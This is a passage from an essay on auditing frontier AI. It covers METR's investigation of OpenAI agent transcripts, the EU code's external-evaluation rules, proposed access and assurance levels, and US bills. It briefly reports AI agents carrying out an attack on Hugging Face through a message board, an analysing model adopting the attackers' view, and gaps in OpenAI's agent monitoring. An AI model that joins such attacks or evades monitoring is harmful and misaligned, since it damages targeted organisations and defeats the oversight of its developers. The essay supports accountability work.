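The investigators also checked whether they had the right records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This check is a good defence against a hand-picked sample, although OpenAI also supplied the messages.

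The investigators could not read everything in six days, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They caught the model making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view. They noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out. Their account of the agents' motives is therefore probably less reliable than their counts of agents and messages.

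In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported gaps in OpenAI's agent monitoring that were visible only from inside the company.

### External evaluations under the EU code

OpenAI could have refused to give METR access. By contrast, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, in addition to the company's own tests. This requirement is in Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter. The code's copyright chapter gives rights holders a way to complain.

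A company can skip the required external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception raises a problem similar to New York's, because the company first decides for itself whether the exception applies. But the company has to justify that decision to the European Commission's AI Office, while a New York employer that considers its tool exempt does not have to tell anyone.

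Evaluators are entitled to suitable access to the model, information about it and time to test it, but how much is suitable is unclear. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the code allows "appropriate" access to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but doesn't describe any of them. Past practice sets a low standard. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test it.

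The duty is also new. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, only since August 2, 2026. Four months is too short to judge whether the threat of fines will improve the evaluations.

### Proposed levels of access and assurance

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match each to one of the code's undefined standards:

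| Level | The evaluator gets | Standard in the code | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | State of the art | A release with much greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | More innovative | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

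The match is their own interpretation, and the Commission could choose another. If it accepted AL1 for every model, an external evaluator might see little more than a paying customer does, but would still see the model before release. Early access matters because the company can still delay the release or add safeguards.

Giving auditors deeper access can prevent false alarms as well as missed dangers, because an auditor who knows how the model will be deployed can tell whether a worrying result would occur in the real product. Besides the risk of leaks, the main drawback is that it takes up the company's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and a single employee who handles the auditors' requests.

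White-box access would have done little to improve New York's audits, because their main gaps are in the applicant records. In the experiment with small neural networks, white-box access also helped less than extra queries in measuring a fairness gap. A law should therefore specify both the records an auditor needs for each question and the depth of access to the model.

Brundage and colleagues focus more on how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. They describe the lowest of their four assurance levels as the best of current practice and recommend it for all developers of the most capable models. The second level, their near-term goal for the leading companies, would give auditors more internal information and make them rely less on what the company tells them. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

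They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. The attack on Hugging Face supports this proposal, because an audit limited to released products would not have covered the internal model behind most of the attack. Auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions change. Automated checks could monitor the product for changes between full audits.

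Many of these ideas are untested for AI. Some of the paper's many co-authors also work for organisations that evaluate models or insure against AI risks, and could gain from a large market for audits. But evidence from New York strongly supports the proposal to audit the auditors, because the department there missed most of the problems that the comptroller found. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

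### Paying and choosing the auditor

Local Law 144 bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient to keep its customers, or employers may not have published the failures.

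METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for such work. It accepted free API credits and used about $400,000 worth to analyse the transcripts. This is less worrying than a fee, because METR used the credits for the investigation itself. METR depends on OpenAI more for access than for credits, and the company can refuse access next time.

METR's investigators wrote in their report that they worried they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions.

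OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the internal model was trained and used. As a safeguard, METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly where material is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contained.

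A commenter responding to the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, and suggested that the law might have to require this after serious incidents.

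Brundage and colleagues propose milder safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company and wait for a set period before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, a regulator could charge every developer a fee and assign the auditors itself. That would stop companies from choosing or paying their own auditors, but the auditors would still need a legal right to see records and publish their findings.

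### Bills in Congress

In early December 2026, no US federal law required formal audits of the most capable AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals. All three would set up evaluations under a new Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models.

The three proposals differ in how much they would demand of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, and developers could not choose or remove them. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.
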